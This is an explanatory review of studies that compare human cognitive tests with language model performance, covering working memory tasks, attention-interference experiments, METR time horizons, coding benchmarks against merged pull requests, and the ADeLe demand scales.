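People can usually repeat only about seven digits and reverse about five, so they score zero on the digit tests. Models that could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly made many mistakes when reversing 15. All the digits are in the input in both tasks, so the models' difficulty was in manipulating the digits rather than storing or finding them.

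The larger models had less of this difficulty. Reversal accuracy rose from 21% to 59% between the smaller and larger Gemma models, from 18% to 83% for Llama, and from 0% to 51% for Qwen. Across the six models, parameter count correlated at 0.82 with average performance on the span tests.

De Langis and colleagues describe the n-back results as human-like, which is true mainly at 3-back, where the models averaged 74%. At 2-back the models averaged 77%, and none reached the human score of 91%. So the models were far better than people at repeating digits but worse at comparing a letter with the one two places back.

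### Changing rules and distracting letters

The same study included two tests of executive control. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the card game with unannounced rule changes that Hendrycks and colleagues also use. In this version, players had to work out from feedback whether the rule was colour, shape or number, and each rule lasted 10 to 15 turns.

Healthy adults get about 77% of the cards right. With instructions like those people receive, five of the six models scored between 30% and 32%, and the sixth scored 12%. Applying one of the three rules at random on every turn would score about 33%, so the models seem to have learned almost nothing from the feedback.

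de Langis and colleagues then told the models what to do: keep the same rule after "correct", and switch to a different one after "incorrect". Anyone who followed this advice would make about two mistakes after each change of rule. The first comes from using the old rule, and each later guess has an even chance of being right, which adds one more mistake on average. For a rule that lasts 12 turns, that gives 10 correct answers, or 83%. The models scored between 28% and 50%. A third version of the prompt, with the information arranged under headings, raised the best score to 52%.

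The models' errors also differed from people's. People tend to keep using the old rule after it changes, and such errors made up 12% of their answers, while all other errors made up 9%. The models rarely did this, because they had never settled on a rule.

The flanker task tests the ability to ignore distractions. The player gives one response if the middle letter of a row is X or C, and another if it is B or V. In X X C X X, the surrounding letters call for the same response as the middle one, but in B B C B B they call for the wrong one. People get 93 to 96% of the conflicting rows right, though more slowly than the matching ones. The models got 40 to 60% right, about what they would get by guessing between the two responses.

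Writing out intermediate steps fixed most of the flanker errors. Accuracy on conflicting rows rose from 47% to 91% for the small Llama model with a version trained to reason, and from 64% to 98.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, the models wrote hundreds of tokens or more to answer a question that a person answers in less than half a second. Reasoning helped much less with card sorting. The reasoning version of Llama scored at most 30%, a small Qwen3 model reached 53%, and some attempts were still unfinished after 30,000 tokens.

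From these results, de Langis and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in language models is executive control rather than working memory. They also report that the two are not linked in models as they are in people, but they give no correlation to support this. Their published scores allow a rough check. Across the six models, scores for reversing digits and sorting cards correlate at 0.32, 0.74 and 0.32 for the three versions of the card-sorting prompt. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1.

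Operation span, which is closer to the tests that predict card sorting in people, correlates at about −0.1 with the scores from the prompt that included advice. But all six models scored above 90% on operation span, so their scores varied too little to reveal much of a correlation. The study gives good evidence that these models had strong storage and weak control, but it can't show whether models with better working memory also tend to have better control.

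### Finding the right letter and misreading it

The n-back test has the longest history in research on AI memory. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave it to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each sequence had 24 letters, 8 of which were matches. A model that always answered "no match" would be right 67% of the time, so they preferred sensitivity (d′), a measure that corrects for a bias toward one answer.

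Sensitivity (d′) compares the hit rate (the share of matches that the test-taker reports) with the false alarm rate (the share of non-matches that the test-taker calls matches). It is the difference between the two rates after each is converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 84% is one standard deviation above the middle and a false alarm rate of 16% is one below, so d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the two rates are equal, the answers don't distinguish matches from non-matches, and d′ is 0.

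GPT-3.5's sensitivity (d′) fell as n rose and was about 1 at 3-back. Gong and colleagues set their own threshold for the capacity limit, a d′ of 1, and concluded that the model had a capacity of around three, similar to people's. GPT-4 did far better, but they did not test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

A low score can also mean that a model has misunderstood the task. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) reports that Hu and Lewis showed in 2025 that weaker models drift to an easier task than the one they were given. For example, a model might compare each letter with the one two places back instead of three. Its answers would then be weak evidence of its capacity.

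Gong's own study controls for this and looks inside the models to find the source of their errors. It covers 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved examples, and the models saw the correct answers to earlier letters, so one mistake could not lead to another. The comparison that best fitted a model's answers was the wrong one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at 4-back or above.

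Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Most false alarms came from lures, which are letters that match an item close to the right position. In a 2-back task, the final R in the sequence R, K, T, R is a lure because it matches the letter three places back instead of two. At 2-back, the typical model wrongly accepted 79% of the lures one place away from the target but only 4% of other non-matches, and people also mistake lures for matches.

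Either of two problems could cause these errors. Attention may be too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring positions, so the model retrieves the wrong letter. Or the model may attend to the right letter, but information about other letters interferes with the decision.

To tell them apart, Gong first identified the attention heads that matter for the task. He ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, then copied one head's output from the first run into the second. If this moved the model's answer towards that of the first run, the head was important. He then measured where the five most important heads attended when the model missed a real match. They attended more to a neighbouring position than to the target in only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back.

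In about half the misses, attention was on the target but the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. In about a third, the output pointed to the right answer but later layers did not preserve it. The test of attention is fairly lenient because it compares the target only with the positions on either side.

In 91 to 96% of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a neighbouring position received more attention than the target. Gong explains that the heads search for a matching letter, which on these trials is at the lure. The model then has to detect that the match is in the wrong place. A simple classifier could read this from the model's internal activity, and at 2-back it correctly identified 95% of the lures that had caused false alarms. So the model had computed where the matching letter was, but this information had little effect on its answer.

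A classifier can find information that a model doesn't use in its decisions, so Gong also changed the models and measured the effect on their sensitivity.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Concentrating attention more sharply in the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Removing half the information about which letter each distractor was | +0.60 |
| Removing random dimensions of the model's internal activity, as many as encode the letters | −0.03 |
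| Replacing the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages | −0.93 |

Removing distractor information helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. It reduced false alarms from 20–30% to about 10% and hardly changed the hit rate. In the largest model, it raised sensitivity at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, which is better than the 2.42 that model scored at 2-back with the distractors left in.

Gong gives a simple mathematical account of why the two remedies differ so much. In plainer notation, it is

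d′ = (S + (1 − a) × B) / √((1 − a)² × D + Z)

S is how far a real match moves the model's decision, and B is the bias from distractors, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. D is the variance that distractors add, Z is the variance from everything else, and a is the fraction of distractor information removed.

For example, let S be 3, B be −1, D be 3 and Z be 1. With nothing removed, d′ is (3 − 1) / √4 = 1. Removing half the distractor information raises d′ to 2.5 / √1.75, or 1.89. Sharpening the attention of a few heads removes only the distractor information that those heads let in. If that is 5% of the total, d′ rises to only 1.06.

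This is the best evidence so far that language models are limited by something like interference between memories, which is one explanation for the limit on human working memory. The evidence comes from one kind of task with artificial letter sequences. The remedy requires someone to tell the program which letter is the target, so it can be used to diagnose the problem but not to fix it in practice.

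### A limit that transformers can learn to avoid

Gong also trained small transformers from scratch only on the n-back task. Models with one attention layer got worse as n rose, with sensitivity falling from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back. Models with two layers, and a running record that both layers shared, had a sensitivity between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n, so they made almost no errors.

The second layer helps because one layer can copy the letter from n places back into the current position, and the next part of the network can then compare the two letters directly. With only one layer, the model gets a weighted average of letters, and no fixed weighting can show whether two particular letters were the same.

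Even the smallest model in Gong's main study had six layers, so depth does not explain its errors. The larger models evidently had the capacity to solve the task but had not learned from ordinary text how to use it without interference. This limit differs from the human one because the right training can remove interference from a transformer, at least on one narrow task. Training programmes have done little to enlarge human working memory, and people can't add capacity the way a model can be given more layers.

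### Hidden tokens and changing rules in newer models

The NeuroCognition benchmark of Haznitrama and colleagues tests ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In its test of spatial working memory, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token. After each find, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it yet, until every box has held it. The easy version has 8 boxes and one token, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two tokens.

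The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses that were not avoidable errors, such as reopening a box the player had just found empty. A player who finds 18 of 24 tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 100 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.90, or 0.675.

Eleven people took the test both from memory and with a written history of their moves, which the models always had. The history raised the average human score from 0.90 to 0.98. Participants said most of their mistakes came from forgetting which boxes they had opened, so storage was their main difficulty.

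The strongest models matched or exceeded people when the test was in text. When the models had only pictures of the boxes, their scores fell sharply, and several scored close to zero on the hard version. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on the easy pictures but averaged 0.79 on the hard ones, with large differences between attempts. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

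Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. The claim about models is too strong for the best ones. GPT-5's problem went away when the same boxes were described in text, so it more likely had trouble reading the pictures than manipulating the information. Weaker models also named boxes that did not exist, which suggests the same cause.

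The benchmark's matrix puzzles show a similar contrast. People averaged 81% on a set of picture puzzles but only 43 to 44% on puzzles made of letters and symbols. GPT-5 scored 54% on the symbol puzzles when the answers were multiple-choice and 60.5% when it had to write its own answers. The models as a group did better with text than with pictures.

The models came closest to people overall on card sorting. For each rule, the score is 5 divided by the number of guesses needed to get five in a row right, so ten guesses give 0.5. People averaged 0.78 without a history of their moves and 0.84 with one, and the top models reached this range on text. This greatly weakens the conclusion that language models in general lack the flexibility to switch rules. The models that failed at card sorting in the study by de Langis and colleagues were older and smaller, although the two versions of the test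 also differ in rules and scoring.

The weaker models still made mistakes when they saw the cards as pictures. They usually found the right rule, but then either drifted away from it or returned to one that feedback had already ruled out. Automatic notes that restated the current situation seemed to help with card sorting on the harder pictures, though the result just missed statistical significance. The notes made no clear difference on the box test.

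Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the versions of the tests that people found harder. Their rank correlations with the human order of difficulty were 0.72 and 0.79, compared with a typical 0.79 between two people. For the other eight models, the correlation was close to zero or negative. A high score on one of these tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do worse on the same versions as people.

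### Information that isn't in the text

All these tests leave the relevant information in the model's input. A model playing n-back can look back at earlier letters, which a person can't do. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* that such tests therefore measure the context window. They instead gave 17 models, dating from mid-2025 or earlier, three tasks that require keeping something in mind without writing it down.

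In the simplest task, the researchers asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and wrote a reply for it saying that it had. They then asked whether it was thinking of a particular number, testing each of the ten numbers 200 times and starting afresh each time. A player who had really chosen a number would say yes to exactly one of the ten, so the rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1.

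For seven of the 17 models, the total was 0, because they said no to every number. A few came close to 1. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, but this seems to have been luck, since its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. A total of 1 is also weak evidence of memory, because a model that had chosen no number and said yes at random a tenth of the time would also produce it.

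The next task resembles twenty questions. The model is asked to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, and GPT-4o did so in 173. Huang and colleagues infer that the models had no object in mind and were only trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

A control condition weakens that inference. When the researchers named the object in every question, GPT-4o no longer had to remember a hidden object, but it still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games (79%), compared with 87% when it did have to remember one. Most of the failures must have had some other cause, such as difficulty comparing objects or keeping a long series of answers consistent.

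In the last task, a mathematical trick, the model must think of four numbers, then duplicate, move and remove them according to a list of instructions. If it follows the instructions correctly, the last two numbers will be the same. Models that answered directly succeeded in at most 26% of attempts. Among models trained to reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and OpenAI's o3-mini in 97% of attempts, but o4-mini succeeded in only 36%.

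The successful models could write the numbers down in their reasoning, where attention could reach them, much as a person uses paper, so they did not need a hidden store. For many tasks this makes the missing ability unimportant, but it takes time and works only if the model can write before it answers. Huang and colleagues provide good evidence that the models they tested were poor at keeping unstated choices. Their broader claim that language models have no working memory at all depends on defining working memory as storage outside the text.

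### Giving a model four memory slots

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, tried to make models forget like people. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People repeated an average of 6.9 digits forwards and 5.9 backwards. All nine models reached the maximum of 20 digits forwards. GPT-5.4 also reached it backwards, so within that range it did not show the difficulty with reversal found in older models.

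One task measured how well people and AI models replace old information with new. It gave them statements such as "Alice lives in New York" and, later, "Alice moved to Boston", and asked where people live now. An old address can interfere with remembering a new one, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. Human participants kept track of 6.8 addresses on average. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 10, GPT-5.4 averaged 8.8, and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B averaged 4.6. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to imitate a person, its average rose to almost 10, so its lower score did not reflect a fixed limit on capacity.

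Models mostly did not forget when asked to behave like people with limited memories. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated 20 digits. Wang and colleagues therefore built a memory with four slots, based on the estimate that people can hold about four chunks. The model could save one labelled note in each slot and had to answer from the notes alone. The table shows how many digits four of the models could recall.

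| Model | Forwards, full text | Forwards, four notes | Backwards, four notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The instructions asked for one to three items in each of the four slots, which would allow at most 12 digits. To recall 19, GPT-5.4 must have put at least five digits in one of its notes. Four slots are a tight limit only if each slot can hold very little. Comparing four human chunks with a million tokens has the same problem, because the number of units is a poor measure of capacity unless the units are alike.

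The models with four slots also forgot differently from people. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time. The four-slot models did so 94% of the time, because they tended to recall the start of the list and leave out the rest. When the researchers only reminded the models that human memory is limited, the rate was 56%, and the models often gave the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle. So even when models matched the average human score, they did not produce it the way people do.

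### How far the limits extend to frontier models

AI models don't share the human storage limit for lists of a few dozen items. Even the 2024 models could repeat 50 digits, and the newer ones no longer struggle to reverse 20. Digit span tests are useful in people because people's scores differ, but they can't distinguish between models that all get the maximum score.

Interference is the human limit most likely to reappear in AI models in another form, but the evidence is clearest in smaller models. In Gong's study, which tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, removing distractor information helped larger models more, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between model size and the gain in sensitivity. This suggests that size alone doesn't eliminate interference. But larger models also relied less on any particular attention heads for the task, so Gong cautions that the details of his account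 may not apply to models larger than those he tested.

Results from frontier models are mixed. On the n-back test used by Wang and colleagues, which combined 1-, 2- and 3-back, people got 87% right, GPT-5.4 got 93% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 98%. GPT-5.4 could recall 20 digits without a mistake, so a lack of storage is unlikely to explain why it lost track of a letter three places back. Interference is a plausible cause, but only an experiment like Gong's could confirm it, and that requires access to the model's internal workings.

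Other models' scores show why such results should be interpreted cautiously. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 100% when it reasoned in writing, while a larger Qwen3 model without reasoning scored 0%. Guessing between "same" and "different" should give about 50%, so the 0% probably reflects a problem with how the answers were formatted.

The finding of poor executive control carries over least well from small models to large ones. The 2024 models did badly at card sorting even with explicit advice, but the best models in the NeuroCognition tests performed like people on the text version. Written reasoning also removed most of the flanker errors in models that were not large. Testing a current model is therefore a better way to find out whether it can switch rules than relying on results from 2024.

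The inputs in these experiments were too short to show how well a model uses a million tokens. Gong's sequences had 24 letters, and Wang and colleagues' reading passages had about 600 words. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with long context windows failed to retrieve information in their input.

The attention formula suggests one reason why length itself could cause trouble. In the earlier example, a letter with a score of 3 got 79% of the weight when it had two competitors with scores of 1. With 1,000 such competitors, it would get only 0.7%. In general, if each of K competitors has a score at least Δ below the target's, the target's weight is at least

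1 / (1 + K × e^(−Δ))

To keep 79% of the weight against a million competitors, the target's lead would have to grow from 2 to about 15. A trained model may well achieve this, since it can learn to give irrelevant text very low scores and divide the search among many heads. But Gong's finding that sharper attention hardly helps comes from inputs where the target had few competitors. In a very long document, a model might fail to find the right passage, or find it and misread it. A good score on a 24-letter sequence would not reveal either problem, so a test of long-context memory has to use inputs that are as long and contain as many similar items as those the model will process in use.

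## Whether human-derived measures predict what AI systems do in practice

A memory test with long, realistic inputs can still be a poor predictor of how well a system will do a job. Employers have the same problem when they test people, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how well mental tests predict job performance.

For years the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31. If test scores and performance both follow bell curves, an employer who hires the higher scorer of two random applicants gets the better worker 67% of the time under the old estimate and 60% under the new one, compared with 50% by chance.

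The dispute is about a correction for range restriction. Companies can measure performance only in people they have hired, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants, and a narrower spread lowers the correlation. Suppose the correlation among employees is 0.30 and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out. The usual formula then gives a correlation among applicants of

1.5 × 0.30 / √(1 − 0.30² + 1.5² × 0.30²) = 0.43

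Sackett and colleagues objected that earlier reviewers had applied such corrections to studies of existing employees. They argued that employers had mostly not used the test to choose these employees, so their scores were probably almost as varied as applicants', and the correction inflated the result. In 2023 In-Sue Oh and colleagues replied that employers had still selected them somehow, so leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low. A later analysis by Sackett's group, using only studies from this century, produced an estimate of 0.22.

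Even a correlation of 0.22 can help a company that hires hundreds of people. But the apparent strength of a proxy depends heavily on how much the cases vary. This matters just as much for the time a task takes a person, a widely used proxy in AI evaluation.

### How METR turns human time into a measure of AI

METR's time horizon relies on the idea that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. They range from picking out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person a few seconds, to tasks that take 30 hours.

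The method has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. Each AI agent (a model with software that lets it act on a computer) attempts each task about eight times.
3. A curve fitted to the results gives the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. This is its 50% time horizon.

The people in the study made over 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. The curve is

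probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

where t is the task's length, h is the agent's horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. It has the same S-shape as the curve behind the ECI, but the difficulty of a task comes from a stopwatch instead of from the models' own scores.

The time a task takes humans predicted AI success well. Kwa and colleagues compared each task's success rate across all models with the logarithm of that time and found an R² of about 0.8, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.9. That is far stronger than any estimate of how well hiring tests predict job performance.

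A 50% chance of success is too low for most work. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, but the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A fivefold gap would put o3's 80% horizon at about 22 minutes. If the same curve held at higher success rates, its 95% horizon would be about 30 times shorter than its 50% horizon, or less than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure 95% horizons with confidence.

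Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing then halves with each extra h minutes, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 80% horizon is

h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 × h

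This is about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured figure is between a quarter and a sixth. A likely reason is that tasks of equal length vary in difficulty for AI, so success falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

Results from repeated attempts support this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later set of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt. If attempts were independent and success depended only on task length, the figure would have been about 60%. So a two-hour horizon means roughly that a system can do half of all two-hour tasks, not that it will probably succeed if it retries one it failed.

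### Where human time stops tracking difficulty

METR's tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000. A range this wide raises the correlation between task length and difficulty, because a long task can be much harder than a very short one even if length is a poor guide to difficulty among tasks of similar length.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but elsewhere the relation was close to METR's assumption. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

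Their version predicted results on unfamiliar groups of tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those from around GPT-4's time. For the strongest models, the two versions gave nearly the same curves.

Human time predicts AI success less well outside software. As Nguyen and Fithian recount, METR found only a weak relation between the two in video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of labour-market tasks. Ord notes that some spatial and physical problems are quick for people but hard for AI, and that AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. The bottleneck argument predicts such exceptions, because the time a person needs depends on human limits.

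How well human completion times predict AI performance also depends on whose times are used. Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents a small set of real problems from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the maintainers, who look after the code and know it well. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

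For example, suppose a fix takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor between 100 minutes and 6 hours. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, METR's curve gives an 82% chance of success based on the maintainer's time, but only 28% to 54% based on the contractor's. A company that used its own experts' times would therefore overestimate the agent's chance of success.

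The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because a program has to be able to score them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their performance improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves.

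### Code that passes tests and code that people keep

Software offers a good check on benchmarks because developers leave public records of which code they accept. The coding benchmark SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real problems in open-source projects. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the tasks in early experiments and that the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025. The paper cites this rise as part of its case that agents can replace people in checking code.

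That conclusion holds only if passing the tests is good evidence that code is ready to use. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) concludes that it is not. In the studies it cites, many patches that passed the benchmark's tests failed a project's wider checks because they had poor style or broke something that used to work. Agents often changed only one file where human developers would have changed several. OpenAI also warned that models may have seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

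Developers usually propose a change through a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fix-related pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers merged many but closed or left open a substantial share. Common reasons for not merging were failed tests and incomplete fixes, but some requests remained unmerged because of timing or how the project organised its work.

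A merge is therefore an imperfect measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a review of 717 closed pull requests from agents, in which a third of the rejections had no visible reason. It also cites an older study of 659,501 pull requests, in which having worked with a project before improved a developer's chances of a merge more than including tests did. Hiring research has a similar weakness because it often uses supervisors' ratings to measure job performance, and these can reflect how well the supervisor knows the worker.

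Code can also need fixing after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human requests in the same projects. If 10% of human requests needed a fix, about 15% of agent requests would. The agent that made the original request also wrote about 70% of the fixes. At the time of the merge, the requests that later needed fixing looked much like the rest, so reviewers had little warning.

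The quality of the agents' code may not fully explain the ratio of 1.62, because developers may give agents different work from what they do themselves. Even so, a benchmark that stops at the first successful test run misses the rejections and the later repairs, so its score is likely to overstate how much usable work an agent produces.

### Rating what each question demands

METR predicts success on a task from the task's length alone. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 kinds of demand that a question can make. Its method, ADeLe, rates each demand from 0 for none to 5 or more.

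Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The time scale is close to METR's measure. One classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while Sally is away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

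GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written descriptions of each level. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect.

Zhou and colleagues then measure a model's abilities. For natural science, they select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for scientific knowledge. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of that demand, and the model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a natural science ability of 4.3. Adding harder questions to a benchmark would lower the model's average score but should leave its ability score about the same. Unlike a factor score, that score also doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample.

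These profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's answers) scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, while hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH. GPQA demands less reasoning but much more scientific knowledge.

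ADeLe can also show what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues judged benchmarks by whether their questions varied widely in how much they demanded of the ability being tested and demanded little of any other. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria. Performance on MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, depended mainly on how much attention a model needed to find the patient's details. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, though, and a set of uniformly difficult logic problems would fail for lack of variety even if it tested only logic.

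### How well the predictions worked

Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each of 15 language models to predict whether the model would answer individual questions correctly. Each program's inputs were a question's 18 demand levels and how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these programs with two others that used the question's text. One used word embeddings, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers, and the other was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

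The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a question a model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The table shows averages across the 15 models, with more weight for those that answered more questions correctly.

| What the program had not seen | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
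|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Any question from that task | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Any question from that benchmark | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On new questions from familiar tasks, the demand levels predicted no better than the fine-tuned Llama, though they needed much less computation once GPT-4o had rated the questions. They did better than the Llama on new tasks, and by a wider margin on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did worse than guessing. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, these differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

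Prediction was weaker for reasoning models than the averages indicate. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest that the benchmarks contained too few very hard questions to reveal where strong models fail.

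Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the method, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. This may be a misreading of the paper, where the AUROC for predicting GPT-4o's success is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. AUROC and accuracy are different measures. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would give an accuracy of 71% but an AUROC of 0.5.

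### Whether ADeLe escapes the bottleneck argument

Several of ADeLe's scales come from human psychology, but unlike other human proxies, ADeLe does not infer one ability from another, the way digit span tests do in people. It measures a model's reasoning with questions that demand reasoning. The 2025 version of the paper also explains that its list of abilities leaves out working memory and processing speed because they are "not very insightful for AI systems".

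The method also allows for bottlenecks. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low, and the surplus in the third can't make up for it. The toy model with separate limits on memory and control follows the same rule.

Human assumptions could still affect the demand levels, since people wrote the descriptions. But models mostly succeeded less often as the levels rose, with a steep fall for attention and a more gradual one for knowledge of the social sciences. This is good evidence that the levels track difficulty for language models on written questions, though the pattern may not hold for images or for long tasks on a computer.

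A larger gap is that ADeLe can miss a limit that none of its scales measures. For example, two questions might have identical ratings even though one contains many near-copies of the fact needed to answer it. If interference between similar items is a real bottleneck in language models, that question would be harder for a reason the attention scale may only partly capture.

The predictions don't prove that the 18 abilities are separate either. In the 2025 version, six scales predicted success almost as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team argues that single measures such as METR's horizon and the ECI explain and predict less than a profile can. A direct test would be to rate METR's tasks on the 18 scales and see whether the ratings predict success better than the time humans take to complete them.

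The team also acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version. The study used new benchmarks to test ADeLe, so the results show that it can predict test scores, but not that it can predict whether a maintainer would accept the work.

### Saturation, wrong rankings and wrong levels

A proxy can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. The table shows invented results for two AI systems, A and B.

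| Failure | Test scores | Share of real tasks done well |
|---|---|---|
| The test is saturated | A 99%, B 99% | A 70%, B 40% |
| The test ranks the systems wrongly | A 80%, B 60% | A 30%, B 45% |
| The test misstates the level | A 80%, B 60% | A 40%, B 30% |

If most systems score near the maximum on a test, it needs harder questions. If a test ranks systems in the wrong order, it is measuring the wrong thing. If it ranks them correctly but misstates how well they perform in practice, a buyer can still use it to choose between two systems, but not to decide whether either is good enough.

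Saturation is the easiest failure to demonstrate. Every current model in the digit span study got the maximum score on forward recall, and METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from the trend. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, less than twice that limit. Nguyen and Fithian think longer tasks would be hard to add, and warn that difficulty might not keep rising in the same way with the time humans need.

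There is less evidence of wrong rankings among AI models tested on similar work. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time, their estimates matched METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.996 after rescaling. Wrong rankings are more likely when a comparison includes people, as with digit span, or covers very different tasks. The best test of rankings for coding agents is whether agents with higher benchmark scores also get more of their work accepted on comparable tasks. Merge rates differ between agents, but developers may also give them different work.

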